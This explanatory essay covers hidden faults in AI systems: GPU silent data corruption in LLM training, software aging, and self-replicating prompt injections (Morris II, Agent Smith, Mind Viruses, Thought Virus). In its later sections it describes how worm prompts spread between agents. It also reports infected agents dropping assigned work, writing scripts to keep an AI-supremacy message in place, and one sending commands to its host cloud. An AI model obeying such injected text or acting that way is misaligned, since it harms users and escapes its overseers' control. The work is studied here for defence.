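# Latent failure modes in networks of AI systems: could a hidden fault or infection cause a catastrophe before anyone notices?

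## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A latent failure mode is a way a system could already fail but has not yet failed. Aircraft, power plants and hospital routines all have them. A network of AI systems is many models or agents that exchange messages, data, code or training material, together with the hardware and software that run them. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or send messages.) In such a network, a latent failure mode could be a defective chip, a flaw shared by every copy of a model, or a piece of text that makes each agent pass it on to the next.

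Some writers on AI risk argue that a fault or infection could sit or spread unnoticed in a large network of AI systems until it caused a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, or the lasting loss of systems that a society depends on. An outage that engineers repair the same day does not count, however much money it costs.

Engineers dealt with hidden defects long before AI, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are normal in complex, tightly connected plants. At least one feature of AI networks is new. A company can run a single model as thousands of agents, so a flaw in the model is present in all of them from the first day.

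### A list of late-stage bugs

Turchin and Denkenberger made one version of the claim in 2018, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They collected several dozen scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction or the end of civilisation, and sorted them by the power of the AI and by whose agency causes the harm. Latent faults appear late in their scheme, among the problems of a "singleton", a single AI that has outgrown all rivals and in effect governs the world. Turchin and Denkenberger expect even this AI to have bugs, as any computer system does.

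Some of the bugs they list are low-level. A radioactive decay could flip one bit in a central computer, perhaps in the stored description of the AI's goal. An AI that rewrites its own code could introduce new bugs with each version, and could lose control of its surroundings while it restarted. "Sleeping" bugs, accidentally left by the first programmers, might appear only very late in development. Others are conflicts between parts of the AI: self-replicating units that work like viruses, "egocentric" subagents that serve themselves, subgoals that become rivals for resources, and test copies of the AI that resist deletion. If the singleton halted, everything it controlled would stop too, including critical infrastructure. Robots that kept running without supervision could develop dangerous behaviour.

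No singleton exists, and much of this does not apply to the networks companies run now. In the same work, Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a closer case, a "narrow AI virus", which is a malicious program with just enough AI to adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and write convincing phishing emails. They think it could become a global risk if the vulnerable hardware were spread across the world or could act across it. A virus in the control systems of nuclear weapons, for example, would not need to infect many machines to pose a global risk.

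They argue that such bugs would survive testing because the number of possible internal states grows combinatorially with the complexity of the system, making testing difficult and eventually intractable. For example, a device with 100 on/off switches has 2^100 possible settings, or about 10^30. A tester that checked a billion settings every second would need about forty trillion years to check them all.

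The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that a large system will always have states nobody has examined, not that any of them is dangerous. Engineers can't exhaustively test ordinary software either, but they manage by testing groups of similar states together, proving some properties mathematically, and building systems to fail safely when they enter an untested state.

Turchin and Denkenberger are also less alarmed about late-stage bugs than their list suggests. They allow that a superhuman AI might design a way to recover from most bugs, such as a "safe mode", and they call late-stage halting a low-probability event. They think the danger from AI peaks earlier, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of them gains global power. They also say a less centralised design, built more like the Internet, might resist bugs better, but with a greater risk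 of war between AIs. A network of agents is roughly such a design, so by their reasoning it should have some protection that a singleton lacks. How much protection it has depends on how different the agents are, since a thousand copies of one model can all have the same bug.

### What happened to Eurisko

The list includes one historical case of self-replicating units. Turchin and Denkenberger write that a self-replicating rule "killed the first self-improving AI, Eurisko". The story is worth checking because, if true, it would be a rare small-scale example of what the claim describes.

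Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko to make discoveries by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program stored each rule in the same format as any other concept, so rules could examine, alter and create other rules. Each concept had a Worth score from 0 to 1,000, which rose when the concept proved useful. Other things being equal, the program gave priority to rules with a higher Worth. Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the first win.

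*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, describes the rule, H59. It was one of the first rules that Eurisko created, and it soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first could not see what it did that was so valuable. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program produced a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

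This kind of trick was hard to stop because Eurisko's rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might write into it. He eventually set aside a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Lenat also describes a rule to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible. The rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted. While working on the programming language LISP, Eurisko found an operation that destroyed the environment it was running in, and Lenat had difficulty preventing this from happening again.

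Lenat's account does not describe Eurisko dying. H59 copied only its name, and Lenat found it and dealt with it. He then describes Eurisko as a working program, with chip design as its main current task and a third tournament ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a different paper for their statement, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). Its abstract discusses why AM, Eurisko's predecessor, ran out of discoveries and why new heuristics were so hard to learn, but does not mention a fatal rule.

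The nearest thing to a self-replicating rule is in a journalist's report, Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Johnson mentions "mutant" rules that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly, trapping the program in an infinite loop, and treats them as ordinary bugs. He also tells the story of the rule that took credit for others' discoveries, in much the same terms as Lenat. None of the three sources, Lenat's 1983 account, the 1984 abstract and Johnson's report, supports the word "killed".

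The true story still bears on the claim, though more modestly. A useless component rose to the top of a system by corrupting the measure used to judge components, and safeguards that the components could rewrite gave no protection. H59 was exposed because its near-perfect score made people curious. A rule that had inflated its own score to a middling 600 might have lasted longer, although Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of running time and removed rules he thought invalid.

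### Fault, error and failure

People use "bug", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably, which makes the claim hard to test. Engineers who study dependable computing mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004). A fault is the underlying defect. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces once something triggers it. A failure is the wrong service that users or other systems then receive.

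Suppose a hospital orders oxygen through a scheduling program, and the programmer forgot about leap years. The fault exists from the day she writes the code, but it has no effect for up to four years. On 29 February, the program calculates the wrong date for the next delivery. The false date in its table is an error, but the hospital still has oxygen, and nobody outside the program could tell that anything was wrong. If a clerk happens to re-enter the date that afternoon, the error disappears without consequence. Otherwise, the order never goes out, the lorry does not come, and the program has failed.

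The chain can then start again somewhere else. The supplier's program plans production from incoming orders, so the missing order is an external fault for that program. It can lead to a wrong forecast and then to a shortage at another hospital. Among AI agents, a failure can spread from one to the next with very few steps in between, because one agent's output is often the next agent's input.

A latent fault is present, but nothing has triggered it and nobody has detected it yet, like the leap-year bug before a leap day arrives. A silent failure raises no alarm because the system reports itself healthy, as when the scheduling program shows a green light on the day the lorry does not come. A monitor is any person, program or model whose task is to notice that a system is misbehaving. Detection lag is the time from when a fault starts to have effects until the people responsible recognise them.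 In the hospital, it runs from 29 February until a nurse or a pharmacist asks where the delivery is.

The chain is the same whether or not the fault was intended. The 2004 taxonomy includes malicious faults, such as planted code that activates on a certain date, as well as honest mistakes, so the same terms apply to accidents and deliberate infections.

AI networks also depend on the people who design, approve and supervise them. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished between active errors, whose effects appear almost immediately, and latent errors, whose effects can stay hidden for a long time. He later called the latter latent conditions. A nurse who takes the wrong drug from a shelf commits an active error. The latent condition is the earlier decision to stock two drugs in similar packaging side by side. In an AI network, a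 latent condition might be a manager's decision to let every agent write to a shared memory. That decision causes no immediate failure, but it determines how far a bad instruction could spread a year later.

Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, and an accident as what happens when the holes line up. The picture is helpful, but it makes accidents rather easy to explain afterwards. Any large organisation has many latent conditions, so an investigator who looks for one after an accident will find it. Finding one beforehand is only weak evidence that an accident is coming.

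### Three forms of the claim

Writers who warn of a hidden catastrophe in AI networks may mean any of three processes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A dormant fault does not change until it is triggered. The sleeping bugs on the 2018 list are dormant faults, and so is a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Monitoring behaviour cannot reveal the fault before it is triggered, so it can be found early only by inspecting the system itself or by hitting on the trigger in testing.

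Slow degradation shows in behaviour from the start, but each step is too small to stand out. A system that loses 0.1 percent of its accuracy every day will have lost about 30 percent after a year, though each day's loss is smaller than the usual variation. The self-improving AI that adds a few bugs with each new version would decline in this way. The decline can be detected from existing measurements if someone compares this month's with those from the same month last year.

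Unlike a dormant fault, a self-copying process grows. Suppose one agent in a population of a million carries an instruction that makes it pass the instruction on, and the number of carriers doubles every day. After ten days, about a thousand agents carry it, or 0.1% of the population. After twenty days, nearly all of them do. A two-week detection lag would be harmless with many dormant faults, but here it would take up most of the time available for stopping the spread. However, copying leaves traces in messages and logs, which a dormant fault does not.

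### Four conditions and their product

Whichever form it takes, the argument needs four things to be true of the same fault or process:

- It exists in the network.
- It persists or spreads, instead of dying out or falling to a routine update.
- Monitoring misses it for long enough that a response comes too late.
- Its effects reach something whose failure is catastrophic.

Call these E, S, M and C. The probability that all four hold is

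P(E) × P(S given E) × P(M given E and S) × P(C given E, S and M).

Each factor after the first is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened, and ignoring that condition can change the result a good deal. If, to use invented figures, the probabilities are 0.9 for existence, 0.5 for persistence or spread, and 0.01 for reaching something catastrophic, and monitors miss 5 percent of all faults, multiplying the four numbers gives about 1 in 4,400. But the 5 percent is an average over all faults. Monitors catch the conspicuous ones early, so the faults that spread far tend to be harder to detect. If monitors miss half of these, the result is about 1 in 440. The correction can also go the other way, since a process that has reached thousands of agents gives thousands of people and programs a chance to notice it.

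Any such product describes a single fault, and a large network has many. If 10,000 independent faults each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 percent. The product also leaves out routes that skip a condition. For example, monitors might promptly notice a process that nobody has the means or authority to shut down, and harm would follow without any failure of detection.

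Turchin and Denkenberger give no numerical estimates. They leave the relative probability of each AI risk to future work and describe late-stage halting only as "low-probability". They do mention fault trees, which Barrett and Baum proposed using in 2017. A fault tree is a diagram in which an analyst traces a disaster back through the failures, and the failures of protection, that would have to combine to produce it. A fault tree for a hidden fault in an AI network would need numbers for the same four conditions, and experiments and incident records can supply them more readily for the first three than for the last.

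## Faults that lie dormant in chips and software

The hospital's leap-year bug stays hidden because its trigger comes only once every four years. Other triggers are just as rare but don't come on a schedule. A race condition, for example, is a bug that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. One triggered a large Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025. A fault can also stay hidden in a part of a system that people seldom use. If a backup generator's fuel pump has seized, nobody finds out until the mains power fails or someone tests the generator.

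Some faults are active every day but produce plausible output. A spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row of a long column, for example, gives a believable total. Such a fault is not strictly latent, but it can go unnoticed for just as long as one that is.

### Chips that miscalculate

Most software relies on a processor either giving the right answer or stopping. Some defective processors keep running and give wrong answers without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

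Google and Meta both drew attention to the problem in 2021. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described some of Google's processor cores (the units on a chip that carry out instructions), which had passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes miscalculated. They called these cores "mercurial" and found a few per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake when it encrypted data and reversed that mistake when it decrypted them. A check on that core therefore found nothing wrong, but other machines that decrypted its data got gibberish.

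At Facebook (now Meta), Dixit and colleagues traced missing data to a single processor core that computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156 (rounded down), though it got 1.1 to the power 52 right. A program used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and left them out. Their paper, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), reports that they tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent faults.

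Such faults still turn up in ordinary computing. The data-security company Rubrik (2026) described on its blog how one processor instruction on one rented cloud machine sometimes returned a wrong result, which made encrypted data unreadable. Audits and stress tests had found nothing. The company eventually identified the instruction and recovered the data.

Training a large AI model gives these faults many more chances to cause errors, because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks or months. Most are GPUs, graphics processors that are good at multiplying large tables of numbers. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, report that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure covers only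 the faults that stopped the run.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that checks calculations while training continues. When a GPU multiplies two tables of numbers, Aegis can add up each row of the result and check the totals against those calculated by a shorter method. Training software also calculates some intermediate results twice to save memory, and Aegis compares the two versions. If a total looks wrong, Aegis repeats the multiplication when the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit.

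Aegis found 18 incidents of corruption on 13 GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate for its own, different chips. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Other checks found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a calculation that Aegis did not cover.

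In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company. Tests before deployment had found only a quarter of the faults, and 40 percent appeared around a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Temperature, clock speed and memory error counts all looked normal on the defective GPUs, so engineers relying on these measurements would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

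Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs, largely because many faults needed a particular trigger. One GPU made errors only when the numbers it multiplied fell within certain ranges. When Zheng and colleagues re-ran the workloads that had exposed the faults, the worst GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while the least error-prone did so about once in 100 million runs. Monitoring could also make a fault harder to detect. On two GPUs, error rates fell when the engineers added code to record intermediate results, perhaps because the extra work changed the timing.

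Lei and colleagues found an even lower detection rate. They ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines with known faults, and the tests identified two. This result somewhat understates how many faults the tests catch, because all eight machines had already passed a round of screening before they entered the cluster. An earlier study they cite estimated that such tests catch about 70 percent of faulty chips, which would still leave nearly a third in service.

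### What corruption does to a model

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one at the same time. They used settings that make healthy machines produce identical results, down to the last bit, so any difference came from the fault.

Most of the damage was small. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a correction called the gradient, which the software recalculates at every step. The faults altered the gradient by at most 5.1 percent of its size. The loss, a measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, but the weights diverged. On one faulty machine, they matched the healthy model's weights for 450 steps and then moved away quickly.

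The drift was less serious than it sounds. On most of the machines, the weights separated at a similar speed regardless of how many errors the machine made, which suggests that a small disturbance was enough to lead training to different weights that worked about as well. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, training it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and their answers differed from its answers by no more than reordering the training data would cause.

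In one severe exception, the loss on one machine jumped shortly before the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored 0 percent on a task where the healthy model scored 91 percent. Similar jumps on two other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

These results could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a real cluster. All 15 machines had failed a test, so faults that escape testing might behave differently. But each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, whereas a single GPU in a cluster of 10,000 contributes only a small part of each gradient, so averaging dilutes a small error. However, Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that sometimes returned infinity instead of an ordinary number, and an average that includes infinity is infinite however many healthy GPUs contribute to it.

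Experiments with artificial faults show the same mixture of harmless and serious effects. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports that, in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, some errors acted like harmless noise, while others caused jumps in the loss, invalid numbers or lasting changes to the weights. Repeating the latest training step after an alarm largely prevented the harm. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of an error depended on its location, and that errors had lasting effects when they struck the calculation of how relevant other words are to the one being processed. Protection against such errors slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

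Watching the training loss is a poor substitute for this kind of protection. When Zheng and colleagues planted faults, this method caught only 16 percent of them, on average 127 steps after the corruption. Their own system, which replays a suspicious stretch of training on two groups of GPUs and compares the results, caught 91 percent, after an average of three steps.

Hidden faults therefore do exist in AI hardware, and ordinary monitoring often misses them, but the evidence that they could do great harm is much weaker. A defective chip does not infect other chips. A model that scores zero would fail its first evaluation, so its developers would not copy it into thousands of agents. A corrupted model that kept its test scores and behaved badly only in rare situations would be more dangerous, and the accuracy tests that Ma and colleagues used would not expose it. Still, random damage seems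 unlikely to produce such a model, because the damage would have to alter one kind of behaviour and leave the rest intact.

### Silent errors in training software

Hardware faults and software faults are easy to confuse. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers at ByteDance who spent days or weeks looking for a bug in correct code, because a defective GPU had corrupted a number some steps before the program crashed. A software bug was also mistaken for a hardware fault when one Aegis alarm came from training software that had read invalid data and written its output to the wrong part of memory.

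Like a faulty chip, a bug in training software can make a model worse even though the program finishes and the loss falls. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, copies of certain weights that should have been identical on different GPUs diverged for days before the developers noticed, with no clear sign in the loss.

*Training with Confidence* (2025), by Jiang, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, presents TrainCheck, a tool built to catch errors of this kind. It first runs sample training programs that are known to work and records their function calls and the values of important variables. From these records it infers rules that always held, and the conditions under which each applies. For example, a rule might be that every GPU has the same copy of a shared weight after each update. TrainCheck then checks the rules during a real training run and can report a violation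 long before the model's scores suffer.

The team recreated 20 silent errors that had occurred in practice, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six unknown bugs in widely used software libraries. The detection rate is probably flattering, because people had already found those 20 errors by other means. The six new bugs are better evidence that the method can find faults nobody was looking for. TrainCheck is unlikely to find a bug that the sample programs share with the real run, since the faulty behaviour would look normal.

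### Faults that build up while a system runs

Some software works correctly when it starts but gets worse the longer it runs. It may fail to release memory it no longer needs, leave files locked, or accumulate rounding errors. Huang, Kintala, Kolettis and Fulton described this process, software aging, in *Software Rejuvenation* (1995). They proposed stopping the program at a convenient time and restarting it from a clean state. This requires some planned downtime, which is worthwhile if an unplanned failure would be worse. Restarting clears what has accumulated but doesn't fix the underlying fault, so the program starts aging again.

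On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office (GAO) report on its investigation for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The battery's computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer cut them off to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so its clock was wrong by

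3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The computer used the time to predict where the radar should look next for an approaching missile. The GAO calculated that an error of 0.34 seconds shifted the search area by 687 metres. The radar found nothing there, and the battery did not fire. After eight hours, the shift would have been only about 55 metres.

The error might have done little harm if the computer had made it consistently. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not others, so the two errors no longer cancelled when the computer subtracted one time from another.

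Monitoring had at least partly worked before the attack, but the response came too late. Israeli forces had noticed the loss of accuracy and reported it two weeks earlier. On 21 February, the Army's Patriot office warned users about "very long" running times but did not explain how long that was. A restart would have reset the clock within a minute or two. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

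A restart can also make a fault harder to find. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in a GPU, Lei and colleagues restarted the GPU, and it passed every test. A month later, the corruption returned and the tool reported the same fault. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the later behaviour of a long-running AI agent can depend on saved task lists, permissions and credentials. A restart that reloads these records also reloads any mistakes in them.

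### How much periodic tests achieve

Many safety devices, such as relief valves and programs meant to cut off a misbehaving AI agent's access, are idle nearly all the time. If one fails while idle, nobody knows until the next test or emergency.

Safety engineers estimate the risk from two numbers: the rate λ of failures that nothing reveals, and the time T between tests. At a time t after a test, the probability that the device has failed is about λt, provided that this is small. The probability rises steadily from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one. Its average is therefore

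average probability of failure on demand = λT / 2.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a calculation of the average probability that a device has an undetected failure. In its simplest form, this is the rate of hidden failures multiplied by the time between tests, divided by two. If a device has one hidden failure per million hours and its owner tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the probability is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. An owner of 10,000 such devices would have about 44 broken ones on average at any given time, without knowing which ones.

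More frequent tests shorten the time each failure stays hidden, but about 88 of the 10,000 devices still fail each year, however often they are tested. Frequent testing works well if the test finds every failure. If it finds only a fraction c, the rest stay hidden until the owner replaces the device after L hours, and the average share of devices with a hidden failure becomes cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2. The last column of the table uses c = 0.4, roughly the success rate of the GPU stress tests at ByteDance, and a replacement time of five years.

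| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand, perfect test | Hidden failures among 10,000 devices, perfect test | Hidden failures, test that finds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0044 | 44 | 149 |
| One month | 0.00037 | 4 | 133 |
| One week | 0.000084 | 0.8 | 132 |
| One day | 0.000012 | 0.1 | 131 |

With the imperfect test, testing daily instead of yearly removes only 18 of the 149 hidden failures. Keeping the test yearly but doubling the share of failures it finds, to 80 percent, would remove about 70. This favors checks such as Aegis, which examine real calculations on real data and so cover triggers that a stress test lacks. At ByteDance, Aegis slowed training by less than 1 percent.

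The formula also assumes that failures arrive at random and at a constant rate. Chips fit this assumption only roughly, since 40 percent of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared around a year after deployment. Design faults don't fit it at all. The Patriot's clock error was present from the start in every battery with the same software, and it had the same effect after the same number of hours. Such a fault has no failure rate λ to put into the formula, and a faulty design that has passed a test will normally pass it again. Design faults also don't affect different copies independently, so all 10,000 devices could fail on the same occasion.

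Engineers can estimate how likely an ordinary task is to trigger a design fault by testing the system on tasks chosen at random from real use. If the system completes n tasks without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the probability of failure per task is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that the probability is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

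The result applies only to the conditions of the test. Pan and colleagues add that evidence about an AI system may become invalid when its developer changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the workflow, and that the affected parts then need new tests. A company with enough computers can put an agent through 30,000 short tasks in a day. But a fault that appears only after an agent has run for a month takes a month of testing to find, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

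## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

Text can spread a fault from one AI agent to another, whereas a defective chip can spoil work that passes through it but can't make another chip defective. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in somebody's document as if it were an order from its user. Security researchers call such a planted order a prompt injection. A self-replicating prompt is text or an image that also makes the model repeat it in output that other models will read.

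An agent reads an email, a file or a message containing a prompt that tells it to copy the prompt into something it writes. A second agent reads the copy and does the same. If the agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, each one must also save the prompt somewhere it will look later, such as a memory file. Chain letters spread in much the same way, by asking every reader to send them on. Anything else the prompt asks for, such as deleting files, is separate from the copying.

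Any of these steps can fail. The agent may ignore the prompt, leave it out of a summary, or write nothing that another agent reads. How far the prompt spreads depends on how often every step succeeds. Epidemiologists have a measure for this kind of spread.

### When an outbreak grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects in a population not yet infected. In its simplest form,

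R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days an agent stays infected.

Suppose an infected agent writes to five others a day, has a 10 percent chance of infecting each one, and carries the prompt for three days before someone clears its memory. It then infects an average of 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 others, so R is 1.5. If R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last. At R = 0.9, for example, one infected agent leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 infections, including its own, and then the outbreak ends. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of agents to infect.

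The standard model also predicts how many agents a large outbreak will reach. Let z be the share of agents infected by the end. Each infected agent passes the prompt on R times on average, to agents chosen at random, so the average agent receives it Rz times. The probability that a particular agent never receives it is then e^(−Rz), and the agents that never receive it are the ones that escape, so

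z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

For R = 0.9, the only solution is zero. For R = 1.5, the nonzero solution is about 0.58, since 1 − e^(−1.5 × 0.58) ≈ 0.58. The last column of the table gives 1 − 1/R, the share of agents that would have to be immune beforehand to bring R down to 1.

| R | Share infected in a large outbreak | Immune share that prevents one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No large outbreak | None needed |
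| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |

An R above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak, because the first few carriers may happen to infect nobody. In this model, a single infected agent fails to start a large outbreak 42 percent of the time at R = 1.5 and 20 percent of the time at R = 2.

Several of the epidemic model's assumptions don't hold in networks of agents. Agents don't meet at random, since their tasks determine who reads whose output. The prompt can change as agents paraphrase it. Agents that run the same language model tend to be susceptible or resistant together, so the chance of transmission may be close to zero in one company's network and close to one in another's. In the epidemic model, an agent can't catch the same infection twice, but clearing a real agent's memory usually leaves it as susceptible as before.

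*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on AI agents, found that the attack succeeded 84 percent of the time on the most compliant model and 40 percent of the time on the most cautious one. With five contacts per cycle, each infected agent would infect an average of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle with the compliant model and 5 × 0.4 = 2 with the cautious one. If 5 percent of infected agents recover in each cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles, and the estimates for the whole infection rise to 32 and 21. Because recovered agents can catch the worm again, it doesn't die out, and about 95 percent of agents are infected at any time even with the cautious model. The study measured the success rates but only calculated the outbreak, and the result depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts.

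### The first demonstrations

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the first well-known worm of this kind in 2024 and described it in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They named it Morris II, after the program that spread across the early Internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that look up old messages when they draft a reply. The assistant saved incoming emails automatically, so it stored the worm's prompt without anyone clicking anything. When the assistant later retrieved the email containing the prompt, the model copied the prompt into its reply, along with private information from other messages. The researchers tested the attack on Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA.

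*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text. It simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and stored the images they received, all running the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5. One agent began with an image whose pixels had been adjusted to control the model. After about 30 rounds of chat, nearly all the agents had the image and were producing harmful output. The simulation's conditions were close to ideal for an epidemic, because the agents mixed at random, passed on exact copies of the image and all ran the same model.

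In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari had agents pass a written prompt directly to one another. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), infections followed a logistic curve, rising quickly at first, then levelling off as fewer uninfected agents remained. They spread faster when all agents shared one message history than when each saw only some of the messages. In most of the systems tested, a prompt that copied itself worked better than one that did not.

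### Beliefs that spread through a team

Morris II relied on software that stored incoming text word for word. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would pass on an idea after another agent had persuaded them of it in ordinary conversation. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

In the experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. One had standing instructions to hold a belief and spread it, and could only send messages to the others. The beliefs included the protection of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. A language model had rewritten the instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the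 file clearly advocated the belief.

The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign beliefs spread much more easily. In one team of Claude Haiku agents, most of the other agents took up the cause of whales and began to design software for translating whale calls.

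Infected Gemini agents sometimes stopped their assigned work and wrote scripts to keep the AI-supremacy message in place. In one of 20 trials, an agent went further and sent commands to the cloud system that hosted it.

The infection also depended heavily on the first agent, which could message everyone throughout the test. When it could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, few agents adopted the belief. For an idea to spread through a large network, newly convinced agents would have to convince others many times in succession.

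### Whether later copies still infect

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a subtler influence that weakened as it spread. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a preference by training on text that doesn't mention it. The team tested whether a preference could also pass through conversation along a chain of six agents. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those that made a model favour a certain animal. For instance, telling the model Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then gave the first agent such a number, told it to spread its love for the number, and asked every agent about animals after the conversation. They discarded the conversations in which an agent mentioned the animal, which made up under 1 percent of the total.

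On average, the ten numbers chosen for lions made the first agent name the lion 427 times as often as normal, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from talking about any numbers, not these ten in particular. Compared with randomly chosen numbers, the lion numbers raised the rate about twentyfold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. The sixth agent showed a statistically significant effect over random numbers for only three of the ten animals.

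Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made a model less truthful, and tested them in a chain of three agents. The model normally answered 78.7 percent of questions about common misconceptions correctly. By the third agent, accuracy was around 74 percent both for numbers chosen to make the model more truthful and for those chosen to make it less so, with an average difference of only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the loss therefore came from the conversation rather than the choice of number. The version of *Thought Virus* listed for the ICML machine-learning conference replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the earlier title with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better.

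An explicit instruction to copy can last much longer. In a second experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues had an infected agent talk to an uninfected one, erased the conversation for both, and then paired any newly infected agents with fresh partners. Only what an agent had written to its own files could carry over to the next hop. Some prompts kept infecting new agents for ten hops while their content faded. One that began with the rights of AI systems ended up describing a vague tradition in which each mind recognises the next. Another lost its praise of American dominance and became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on.

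Prompts that told each agent to copy them word for word kept their content better. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved four that asked for a concrete action, from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting the user's files. The prompts' infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant, and all four were still spreading after 20 hops. Some copies had changed by then, and a few of the changed versions infected new agents more often than the original. This is natural selection on a very small scale, and the setup helped it, since the researchers removed all the agents' other files.

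The infection rate depended on where an agent saved the prompt. Most agents saved it in the file that held their standing instructions, which the software loaded at the start of every session. These agents infected 55 percent of their next partners. The 12 percent that saved it elsewhere infected only 17 percent, usually because they never mentioned the prompt. About half of all meetings led to an infection, so an infected agent would need to meet more than two others, on average, for the prompt to keep spreading.

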